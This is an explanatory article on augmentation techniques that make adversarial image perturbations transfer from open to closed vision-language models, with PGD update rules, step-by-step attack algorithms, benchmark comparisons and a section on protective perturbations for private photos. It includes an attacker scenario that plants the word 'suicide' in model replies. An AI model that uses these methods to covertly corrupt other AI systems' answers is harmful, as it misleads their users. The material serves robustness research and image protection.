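# Augmentations that make adversarial attacks transfer between vision-language models, and their use to protect images

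## What is a transfer attack on a vision-language model, and where does augmentation come in?

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image's pixels, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model misread the image. For example, the model might describe a photo of a dog as something else, or give no useful description at all. Computing a perturbation requires access to a model's weights and gradients, which companies keep private for their commercial models. In a transfer attack, people instead compute the perturbation on an open model and then give the altered image to the closed one. The basic version of this attack fails more often than it works. Augmentation, which means randomly altering the image during the computation, is one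 of the less demanding ways to improve the odds.

### The parts of a VLM

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model takes them in along with the user's prompt and writes the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write this as one nested function. With $x$ for the image, $p$ for the prompt, and $E$, $M$ and $G$ for encoder, projector and language model:

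$$\text{answer} = G\big(M(E(x)),\,p\big)$$

The language model gets all its information about the picture through $E(x)$, so a large enough change to $E(x)$ will probably spoil the answer, whichever language model is used.

Many VLMs also have the same $E$. Training a vision encoder from scratch is expensive, so the builders of early open VLMs such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 took an existing encoder and an existing language model and trained a projector between them. The encoder usually came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image but doesn't write answers, or from a relative of CLIP. *Transfer Attack for Bad and Good* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 versions of VLMs from four families. Nine use the encoder EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, and the other six use CLIP ViT-L/14. Their language models vary far more. Newer VLMs are less likely to share an encoder. For example,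 Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, which Zhang and colleagues tested, each have their own.

### The perturbation and its budget

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, $F$ for the whole VLM and $y^{*}$ for the text that the attacker wants to get back. A targeted attack is then a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\,p),\,y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

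The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the target text a high probability. The constraint prevents any single colour value from changing by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, but programs usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, so papers write a budget of 16 levels as 16/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat 16/255 as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues allow half that. An untargeted attack has no $y^{*}$. It pushes the output away from the correct answer, and any wrong answer counts as success.

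The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. One step goes like this:

1. Run the current image and the prompt through the model and compute the loss against the target text.
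2. Work backwards to the pixels. The gradient gives, for every colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little.
3. Throw away the size of each gradient and keep its sign.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip: if a value has left the budget, put it back on the edge. Keep it between 0 and 255 as well.

In one line:

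$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_k}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x_k,p),\,y^{*})\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign where this update has a minus, because they raise the loss on the correct label. Cheng and colleagues also write a plus, although their objective is to lower the loss on a target, so their pseudocode needs a minus when implemented with an ordinary loss.

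If a pixel's red value is 120 and the budget is 16/255, the attack can change that value to anything from 104 to 136. With a step size of 1/255, each step moves it by 1. If the gradient there is +0.0007, more red means slightly more loss, so the attack lowers the value to 119. A gradient of +70 would also lower it to 119, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign stays the same, the value reaches 104 after sixteen steps, and clipping stops it from going lower. But the sign can change as the other pixels change, and the value then goes back up. Cheng and colleagues run 1,000 steps with these settings, so most of the run goes into rearranging values that could have reached the edge of the budget much earlier. Their 300 images took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU, or roughly five minutes each.

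A change of sixteen levels to one pixel is negligible, but PGD chooses the direction of change for all 338,688 colour values in a 336 by 336 pixel image to serve a single goal.

### Why it fails on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, then gives the finished image to a victim model whose internals the attacker can't see. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the victim. The success rate can be much lower on the victim than on the surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images made with an iterative attack (PGD without its random starting point) on the image classifier ResNet-50 fooled that model 99.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, a classifier with a different architecture, only 7.5% of the time.

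The standard explanation for poor transfer is that the attack overfits the surrogate. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) compare crafting an adversarial image to training a model. The pixels correspond to the model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the test data. In this analogy, plain PGD fits hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a single training example, so we would expect it to generalise poorly.

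Some evidence for this is that attacks that optimise less on the surrogate can transfer better. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared an attack that takes one large step with an iterative one, using the classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate for both. The one-step attack had a lower success rate on Inception-v3 itself (64.6% against 99.9%) but a higher one on the related Inception-v4 (23.5% against 14.8%).

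Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation more specific to VLMs, which is that different models rely on different parts of the image. They took the fifth of image patches that mattered most to each of two models and measured the overlap (shared patches divided by all patches in either set). The overlap between CLIP ViT-L/14 and another encoder, SigLIP, was 0.156, only slightly above the 0.11 or so expected from two random picks. Between LLaVA and its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, it was 0.112, no better than chance, yet this was the pair across which their attacks on LLaVA transferred best. Differences in where models attend may well matter, but they can't be the main factor in whether a perturbation transfers.

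### Where augmentation comes in

Crafting an attack on a single surrogate model is like training on a single example, so adding surrogates helps. An attacker can attack several together (an ensemble), but then has to run every one of them at every step. Augmentation gets some of the same effect from a single model. Lin and colleagues call this "model augmentation", because a model with a transformation in front of it, $F(t(x))$, is in effect a slightly different model. Shrinking, shifting or darkening the image before it goes in therefore creates a new surrogate without any training.

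The objective becomes an average over random transformations $t$ from some collection $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(t(x+\delta),\,p),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

Researchers estimate that expectation by sampling instead of computing it exactly. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) draw new random transformations at each step, so the randomness averages out over the run. They wanted to make an object, such as a 3D-printed turtle, that one classifier would mistake for a rifle from any angle, rather than an attack that transfers between models. Xie and colleagues used random transformations for transfer. They randomly resize and pad the image on only about half the steps, so that the other steps still use the original image.

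In the algorithm above, only the computation of the loss changes. Step 1 runs $t(x_k)$ through the model where it used to run $x_k$, and the gradient in step 2 then passes back through the transformation to the original pixels:

$$\nabla_{x_k}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x_k,p),\,y^{*})\quad\longrightarrow\quad\nabla_{x_k}\,\mathcal{L}(F(t(x_k),p),\,y^{*})$$

The attacker still takes the sign of the gradient, adds a small step to the untransformed image and clips the result, so the transformation does not appear in the final image. For example, an attacker can print random words across the picture at every step (typographic augmentation) and still finish with an image that contains only faint noise within the budget and no words.

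Some invented gradients for the earlier pixel, with its red value of 120, show the effect of augmentation. On the exact image the gradient is +3, so plain PGD lowers the value. On four shifted copies it is −1, −2, −1 and −2. The average over all five is −0.6, so the augmented attack raises the value. The +3 depended on exactly how the image lined up with the encoder's grid, and another model is unlikely to share it.

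In the test by Xie and colleagues, random resizing and padding raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, while success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. In theory, a transformation counts only if it leaves the loss on a clean image about the same. Lin and colleagues set this condition because otherwise the "new model" is simply a worse one. Shrinking easily meets it. Printed words and pasted patches add new content to the image, so it is less obvious that they should help.

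### Transfer across language models, encoders and prompts

"It transfers" can mean several things for a VLM, and they are not equally hard.

In same-encoder transfer, the victim has the surrogate's vision encoder but a different language model. The main comparison by Cheng and colleagues measures this kind of transfer. They computed perturbations on InstructBLIP and on LLaVA-v1.5 and tested them on 13 victims, all of which, by their own listing, use the same encoder as their surrogate. Even with a shared encoder, plain PGD got a chosen word into only 6.6% to 26.3% of the replies from the eight victims tested with the InstructBLIP images, and into fewer than 3% from the five tested with the LLaVA images. Zhang and colleagues tested VT-Attack, an untargeted method that disturbs the encoder's output vectors, on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both use CLIP ViT-L/14. On captions, it succeeded 46.0%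 of the time against LLaVA and 99.8% against OpenFlamingo, which shows how much the rest of the model matters.

Unseen-encoder transfer, where no surrogate uses the victim's encoder, is harder. The same paper provides the cleanest evidence because it holds the victim fixed and changes the surrogate. With LLaVA as the victim and a budget of 8/255, VT-Attack succeeded on 46.0% of images when the surrogate was LLaVA's own encoder. The success rate was 28.4% with either the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 or SigLIP, and 19.2% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Using an ensemble of surrogates does not necessarily test transfer to unseen encoders. Cheng and colleagues also attack InstructBLIP and LLaVA together, but each of their 13 victims still shares its encoder with one of these two surrogates.

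The attack also has to transfer across prompts, because whoever prepares the image must pick a prompt for the optimisation without knowing what a user will type. Cheng and colleagues optimised with "describe the image." and tested with 100 rewordings of it. Plain PGD mostly remained effective, though on the largest InstructBLIP model it fell from 26.3% to 17.9%. However, all the rewordings ask for a description ("Narrate the contents of the picture"). The test doesn't cover questions about one detail, such as the name on a badge, which are a different task.

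### An attacker and an image's owner

Cheng and colleagues tested every method with two target texts. The first, "suicide", represents an attacker who wants a harmful word in the answer to an innocent question. The second, "unknown", represents an owner who wants models to get no information from a private picture. A perturbation made for this second purpose is called a protective perturbation. The computation is the same in both cases, and both people choose the surrogate model, the target text, the perturbation budget and the augmentations, but they can't control the victim model, the prompt, or any resizing and compression after the image is released.

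An attacker can choose which picture to use and needs only some of the attempts to work. An owner has to start from the photos they want to post and must accept any visible noise in them. The owner also needs the protection to hold against every model that anyone might use, including models released after the photo is posted. A 50% success rate is therefore poor protection, even though it would be alarming in an attack.

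### What the measures miss

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which an attack passes its success test. The test changes from paper to paper, and within papers:

| Where | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, image classifiers | The victim gives a wrong label |
| Cheng and colleagues, target "suicide" | The target word appears in the reply |
| Zhang and colleagues, classification and questions | A correct answer turns into an incorrect one |
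| Zhang and colleagues, captions | Another VLM judges that the caption does not fit the clean image |

A reply that wrongly calls a dog a cat fails the "suicide" test but passes all the others, so 26% in one paper may be harder to achieve than 46% in another. Scores also depend somewhat on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues gave 100 examples to four judge models, pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time on average.

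ASR can also count mistakes that the attack didn't cause. On questions about text in images, Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 88.8% for BLIP-2 on clean images, though by their own definition it should be zero. Their strongest attack reaches 93.6%, but nearly all of that comes from BLIP-2 being bad at the task, so the figure is misleading by itself.

For the "unknown" target, Cheng and colleagues use CLIPScore, where lower is better for the owner. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021) as a way to grade captions without human reference captions. CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the caption into a vector $c$, and the score rests on the cosine of the angle between them:

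$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big)$$

The cosines range from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues report values of roughly 24 to 27 for clean images, which appear to be cosines multiplied by 100 instead. Scores also depend on the CLIP model. In Zhang and colleagues' results, LLaVA's captions of clean images average 0.24 with one version and 0.46 with another. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Both papers score captions against the clean image, so the perturbation cannot distort the score directly.

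CLIPScore depends much more on a caption's general subject than on what the caption says about it. In Hessel and colleagues' test, it scored a true caption above a copy with one noun swapped for a plausible wrong one 87.2% of the time. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) found that it misjudges captions whose words have been shuffled. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023), it scored a negated caption above the correct one in 41.36% of cases.

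A small drop in average similarity can also hide many wrong captions. VT-Attack lowered LLaVA's average only from 0.315 to 0.303, but the judge rejected 46% of the same captions. The opposite error is more worrying for an image's owner. If a reply got the whole scene wrong but copied out the address on an envelope, its similarity score would be low even though it had revealed the address.

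## Which augmentations came first, and why did they help?

Researchers developed the first augmentations for attacks on image classifiers, models that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Each augmentation changes the picture in a way that classifiers learn to ignore, such as making it a little smaller or darker, to keep the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. Image-text matching models came later, and attacks on them needed more than these augmentations because a picture has many correct captions but only one correct label.

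### Five augmentations for classifiers

Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, usually called DIM (Diverse Inputs Method), is the oldest of the five. It relies on the fact that a label doesn't depend on an object's exact size or position in the frame.

TIM (Translation-Invariant Method, 2019) relies on position alone. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by up to seven pixels in each direction, computes a gradient for every copy, moves each gradient back into place and averages them all. That takes 225 gradients per step, and TIM gets by with one. It treats the gradient as roughly unchanged by a small shift, in which case the average is just the original gradient blurred by a kernel $W$:

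$$g\leftarrow W*\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(F(x),\,y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. The kernel is Gaussian, so nearby pixels get the most weight. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to change in the same direction, and the perturbation looks more like soft blotches than grain.

In SIM (Scale-Invariant Method), which Lin and colleagues introduced, "scale" means brightness. The attacker divides all the colour values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and averages the gradients from the $m$ copies:

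$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x/2^i),\,y\big)$$

When SIM uses five copies of a picture, a red value of 120 stays the same in one copy and becomes 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 in the four darker ones. SIM relies on models recognising objects more by the contrasts within a picture, which remain when the picture is dimmed, than by absolute brightness.

Admix (2021) overlays a faint random image $x'$ from a different category on the original image $x$. It feeds the surrogate $x+\eta x'$, where $\eta$ is small, and keeps the original label. The assumption is that every model still recognises the main subject under the overlay. Of these five augmentations, only Admix uses content from another picture, so it is the most similar to the pasted patches that people later used on VLMs.

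SIA (Structure Invariant Attack, 2023) cuts the image into blocks and applies a different random transformation to each. One block might be flipped while its neighbour gets darker. The layout stays the same, for example a head above a body above legs, and SIA relies on models recognising objects from that layout even when every part has changed. Transforming each block separately also produces far more variety, since nine blocks and ten transformations give a billion possible versions of a single copy.

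### How they compare when tested alike

Wang and colleagues ran all five under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images. They added each augmentation to an attack with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Without it, the average success rates are:

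| Augmentation | Seven ordinary classifiers | Five defended classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None (momentum only) | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| TIM | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| SIM | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| DIM | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Admix | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| DIM averaged over several sizes (DEM) | 76.4% | 50.2% |
| SIA | 81.0% | 51.7% |

TIM is an exception. It does worse than no augmentation on ordinary classifiers, and on the transformer Swin it cuts the success rate from 28.1% to 19.0%. But against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the image and then cleans it with an image generator, TIM raises the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, higher than even SIA's 27.8%. A likely reason is that cleaning removes fine detail, and TIM's smoothed perturbations contain less of it.

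In the table, DEM uses the same kind of transformation as DIM, the oldest method, but averages the gradient over several resized copies at each step. That change alone puts DEM ahead of Admix and closes most of the gap between DIM and SIA. Part of SIA's lead over plain DIM may therefore come from averaging over more copies, although SIM also averages several copies and gains much less. Wang and colleagues point out that several later augmentations fail to beat DEM, and they blame papers that leave strong older methods out of their comparisons.

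The best method in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random noise and has an average success rate of 96.5% against the ordinary classifiers. When any wrong label counts as success, as it does here, augmentation makes attacks work almost as well on the victim model as on the surrogate.

### Why captions needed more

Image-text matching models have no fixed list of labels, so attacks on them are usually tested on retrieval, using Flickr30K, a collection of about 32,000 photos with five human captions each. In text retrieval, the model gets a photo and must rank one of its captions first. In image retrieval, it gets a caption and must find the photo. An attack succeeds if the model ranked a correct answer first before the attack and ranks a wrong one first after it.

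The five captions can have little in common. For one photo of a man in a hat, one caption mentions that the hat is orange, another that someone crocheted it around beer cans, and a third that the man has pierced ears. A perturbation that moves the image's vector away from "orange hat" may leave it close to "pierced ears", so the model still retrieves a correct caption.

In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Co-Attack, an earlier method that works from one image and one caption. They used ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL, which has the same architecture but different training objectives, as the victim. Of the images that fooled ALBEF, 50.5% failed to fool TCL because of one of the other captions.

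Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore works against all the captions together:

1. Replace one word in each caption so that the caption's vector moves away from the clean image's.
2. Make copies of the image at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size, and add a little random noise.
3. Compute a perturbation that moves every copy away from every altered caption.
4. Go back to the clean caption and choose the replacement word again, this time against the perturbed image.

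With $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the image and text encoders, $t'_i$ for the altered captions and $r_s$ for resizing by a factor $s$, step 3 is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\Big(f_I\big(r_s(x+\delta)\big),\,f_T(t'_i)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon$$

Lu and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues for the idea that models are insensitive to scale, but SGA resizes the image, whereas SIM dims it. With five sizes and five captions, SGA uses 25 image-caption pairs per step, compared with one in Co-Attack. Other captions still caused 28.9% of SGA's successful attacks to fail when the images were transferred from ALBEF to TCL.

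SGA's attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL on 45.4% of text retrievals and 55.3% of image retrievals, with an image perturbation budget of only 2/255. The strongest baseline, Sep-Attack, reached 17.6% and 33.0%. It perturbs the image and replaces a word without coordinating the two. SGA's advantage nearly disappeared against the version of CLIP with a vision transformer (CLIP-ViT), where it scored 33.4% and 44.2% and Sep-Attack scored 31.2% and 45.2%. Replacing one word without changing the image already gave 29.3% and 43.2%, so the image perturbation added very little on CLIP-ViT at that budget.

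Lu and colleagues also added DIM to the older attacks. With Co-Attack, it raised text-retrieval success on TCL from 15.2% to 22.2% but lowered success on ALBEF itself from 77.2% to 47.0%. With Sep-Attack, it lowered every score. They concluded that borrowing augmentations from classifiers is a problem unless the attack also accounts for how images and captions match.

### Augmenting the text and the perturbation

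SA-Attack (2023) augments the images and the text separately, with random changes suited to each. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts more than four types of augmentation in SA-Attack. To choose the replacement word, SA-Attack uses a loss with one term that moves the text away from the clean image and another that moves it away from augmented versions of the clean and adversarial images. The three 2026 papers discussed below leave SA-Attack out of their comparisons, so it is hard to judge how much separate augmentation adds.

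At the ECCV conference in 2024, Gao, Jia and colleagues presented Diverse Region Attack (DRA), which takes its variety from the attack's own history. At step $k$ the attacker has three versions of the picture: the clean image $x$, the previous adversarial image $x_{k-1}$ and the current one $x_k$. These form a triangle, and DRA samples points inside it:

$$\tilde{x}=a\,x+b\,x_{k-1}+c\,x_k,\qquad a+b+c=1,\quad a,b,c\ge 0$$

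Each adversarial image is the clean image plus a perturbation, so the sample equals $x+b\,\delta_{k-1}+c\,\delta_k$. The surrogate therefore receives the unchanged photo plus a diluted mixture of the last two perturbations. Resizing and cropping make the perturbation work on varied pictures, while DRA makes it less dependent on the exact path of the optimisation.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested DRA at 8/255 in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, it reached 46.3% in text retrieval and 56.8% in image retrieval, about ten points above SGA in each. A 2025 extension, SA-AET, also samples from such triangles, but it measures similarity only along the directions that carry most of the meaning in a large set of captions. SA-AET scored 55.6% and 63.9%, and became the baseline for later work to beat.

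### Three methods from 2026

SADCA, the new method by Li and colleagues, changes both the augmentation and the loss. At each step it takes ten random crops, each covering 40% to 80% of the picture, resizes them, and then rotates, flips or brightens them. It also augments the text by joining pairs of captions into longer ones. Attacks on commercial models also rely heavily on random cropping.

Its loss adds negative pairs, which are captions that belong to other photos. The attack moves the image away from its own captions $t_m$ and towards 20 random wrong ones $n_k$:

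$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m}\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(t_m)\big)-0.2\sum_{k=1}^{20}\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),f_T(n_k)\big)$$

SADCA also alternates between captions and images, updating the captions five times and taking ten image steps after each update, whereas SGA computes its image perturbation only once.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) began by computing perturbations on random noise, or on the average of all the photos in the dataset, and adding them to real photos. These perturbations worked as well as ones made from the photos themselves on the surrogate, CLIP-ViT, but did much worse on ALBEF and TCL. Part of an attack's effect therefore seems to be specific to the surrogate and to depend little on the picture.

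Their method, DeBias-Attack, tries to subtract that part. Alongside the main perturbation, it trains a reference perturbation on the average photo plus a little fresh noise. It computes a gradient for each, $g_m$ and $g_r$, and removes most of what they have in common:

$$d=g_m-\beta\,\frac{\max(\langle g_m,g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The fraction measures how far the main gradient points in the same direction as the reference. If they point in opposite directions, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Yu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, which removes 90% of the overlap.

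In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the gradients from all earlier steps. Their method (RAO) mixes these gradients with random weights to get ten candidate directions and takes a trial step along each. It keeps a candidate if the resulting image does better than the clean image. This is a weak test, since the current perturbation should already pass it after a step or two. RAO then computes a new gradient at each point it kept and adds up the signs of these gradients. It also uses random crops, noise, shifts and resizing, along with negative pairs.

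To alter the caption, earlier attacks find the most important word and replace it. RAO tries replacements at every position and compares each new caption with the whole image and five crops.

All three papers test retrieval on Flickr30K with the same four models. Each model is used in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as victims. The fourth model, CLIP-CNN, is a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder. The table shows each method's lead, in percentage points, over the strongest baseline in its own paper, averaged over the three victims and both retrieval directions.

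| Surrogate | SADCA, at 8/255 | DeBias-Attack, at 8/255 | RAO, at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| TCL | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| CLIP-ViT | 5.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| CLIP-CNN | 8.2 | 12.4 | 4.8 |

The columns can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ. SADCA is compared with SA-AET run for 50 steps with SIA added. DeBias-Attack is compared with GLEAM, a 2025 attack that transforms the image as a whole and in parts. RAO is compared with the 2026 attack HQA-VLAttack, except when TCL is the surrogate. In that case the baseline is SimVLA, the method by Ren and colleagues.

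One of the DeBias-Attack figures is also uncertain. For attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, Yu and colleagues report a text-retrieval success rate of 97.7% in their main results but 91.9% in their ablations, apparently with the same settings. GLEAM's 96.3% lies between the two.

Nobody has tested DeBias-Attack and SADCA side by side, but their papers use the same budget and report scores for SGA that agree to within about a point, so a rough comparison is possible. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, DeBias-Attack scores 63.3% and SADCA 64.2%. With the other three surrogates, SADCA leads by 8 to 19 points, but it takes 50 image steps compared with eight for DeBias-Attack.

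Rankings also change with the budget. When Shen and colleagues ran SADCA at 2/255, it fell behind SimVLA with three of the four surrogates.

### Is it the augmentation or the loss?

The clearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who added SIA to two older attacks and left their losses alone. These are text-retrieval success rates at 8/255, with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim:

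| Attack | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| SGA with SIA | 44.9% | 54.3% |
| SA-AET | 36.6% | 45.6% |
| SA-AET with SIA | 54.5% | 79.0% |

A classifier augmentation doubled SGA's success without any change to the loss, which goes against what Lu and colleagues concluded from DIM. They used a quarter of the budget, and DIM is a weaker augmentation. Either could explain the difference.

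The table also shows overfitting. Running five times as many steps made plain SGA slightly worse, but raised the score of SGA with SIA by more than nine points. SIA's benefit depends on the surrogate, however. In transfer from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF, it raised SGA's ten-step score only from 15.6% to 19.3%.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping SADCA's loss and replacing its augmentation with SIA. They present this as evidence for their crops and joined captions. Set beside their main results, it also shows how the new loss compares with SA-AET's when both use SIA. The figures are averages over the three victims and both retrieval directions:

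| Surrogate | SA-AET with SIA, 50 steps | SADCA's loss with SIA | Full SADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 85.0% | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| TCL | 87.1% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| CLIP-ViT | 85.6% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| CLIP-CNN | 56.0% | 60.6% | 64.2% |

With the same image augmentation, the new loss beats the old one for only one of the four surrogates, CLIP-CNN. For the other three, SADCA's lead comes from its crops and joined captions. The new loss is also faster. With ALBEF as the surrogate, SADCA took 4.4 hours on one graphics card, while SA-AET with SIA took 11.1 hours.

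Ren and colleagues are sceptical of elaborate losses. In their early experiments, losses that compare matching and mismatched pairs, as SADCA's does, mostly raised success on the surrogate and did little or nothing for transfer. SimVLA instead uses plain cosine similarity, ignores caption words that don't relate to the picture, and drops the final round of word replacement, on the grounds that repeating it overfits the surrogate. On Flickr30K it beat the best earlier method by 8.01% to 14.71% and took about 36% as long. It also uses an optimiser designed to improve transfer, so simplicity may not explain all of the improvement.

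RAO's ablation separates the parts most cleanly. Shen and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP-ViT, tested them on TCL and removed one component after another:

| Version of RAO | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| Word replacement only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Image perturbation only | 13.9% | 18.7% |
| Image only, without the search over past gradients | 11.6% | 16.6% |
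| Image only, without that search or augmentation | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Augmentation added 6.3 and 7.5 points, about three times as much as the search over past gradients that gives the method its name.

DeBias-Attack is the best counterexample, because its gain doesn't come from augmenting the photo. With ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the victim, Yu and colleagues report a text retrieval attack success rate of 56.9% without the correction and 70.1% with it. Removing all of the overlap instead of 90% of it lowers the rate to 63.9%. If the reference gradient measured the surrogate's bias accurately, removing the last tenth shouldn't lower the score so much, and some of the gain may come from choosing the best value on the test photos. On TCL, the correction made the attack slightly less successful in text retrieval. This fits the theory, since TCL has ALBEF's architecture and probably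 shares some of its biases.

These retrieval scores overstate what a perturbed image can do by itself, because the attacker also edits the captions. Captioning is a better guide for an image's owner, since the model gets only the image. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues each used ALBEF to perturb images, then had another model, BLIP, caption them. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. BLIP scores about 133 on clean images.

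At 2/255, RAO and SADCA lowered CIDEr about equally, to 104.6 and 104.3. Yet RAO led SADCA by 15 points in retrieval from the same surrogate, so much of that lead probably comes from choosing better words. At 8/255, in tests by Li and colleagues, SGA lowered CIDEr to 91.4, SA-AET to 65.7 and SADCA to 50.3. Better methods do more damage at that budget, but for SADCA, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 accounts for a drop of 54 points.

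## How do pasted patches and printed words work as augmentations?

Pasting a flower into a photo of a cat, or printing the word "table" across it, adds something that a model could mention in its answer, whereas shrinking or darkening the photo does not. In *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed printing random words as an augmentation for attacks on VLMs, and compared it with pasting in patches. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Transfer Attack for Bad and Good*. The revised version, which appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2025, presents both augmentations as the team's own methods, with printed words called TATM (Typography Augment Transferability Method) and pasted patches called AIP (Adding Image Patch).

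### The premise

Cheng and colleagues build on earlier work that linked better transfer to using more varied images during the optimisation and to changing the text as well as the image. Any augmentation makes the images more varied. Changing the text is natural for image-text matching models, where SGA rewords the captions in its loss, but a VLM has no captions to reword. They therefore treat the model's own answer as the text, and look for changes to the image that alter that answer. For example, printing "table" on a cat photo might change the answer, while resizing the photo won't.

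The analogy is loose, because typographic augmentation keeps the same target text from beginning to end and changes only the picture.

The argument is that the perturbation has to work against competing content. Suppose the photo shows a cat, the target reply is "unknown" and the printed word is "table". The perturbation has to make the surrogate reply "unknown" despite both the cat and the printed word. Because the word changes at the next step, a perturbation that only suppressed "cat" would often fail, so the optimisation should favour one that produces the target whatever else is in the picture. That might help on a victim model, which responds to different details of the same photo than the surrogate does.

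### Printing words, step by step

Write $t_w$ for the operation of printing the words $w$ on an image, and $F_1,\dots,F_K$ for the surrogates. In the basic version there is only one. Each step of the attack goes like this:

1. Draw one or more random words $w$. Cheng and colleagues use a list of 68,250 words from Open English WordNet, a dictionary database.
2. Draw a prompt $p$. In the basic version it is always "describe the image."
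3. Print the words on a copy of the current image $x_k$.
4. Run the copy and the prompt through every surrogate and add up the losses towards the target reply $y^{*}$.
5. Update $x_k$ with an ordinary PGD step that lowers the total loss, clipped around the clean image.
6. Throw the printed copy away and start again.

In one line:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_k}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(F_i(t_w(x_k),\,p),\,y^{*}\big)\Big)\Big)$$

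The printed words do not appear in the finished image. The paper's pseudocode stores the printed copy in a separate variable, uses it only to compute the loss, and returns the image without the words. The perturbation budget is also too small to allow the words, since a black letter on a light wall would change pixel values by about 200 levels.

The pseudocode contains two errors besides the plus sign mentioned earlier. First, it prints the words on the clean image $x$ instead of the current image, so the loss would never depend on the perturbation built up so far, and the attack would keep adding steps whether or not they work. Second, it clips around the adversarial image instead of the clean one. With steps of 1 level and a budget of 16, that clipping would have no effect, and the perturbation could grow without limit. The steps above correct both errors, and the code behind the experiments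 presumably does too.

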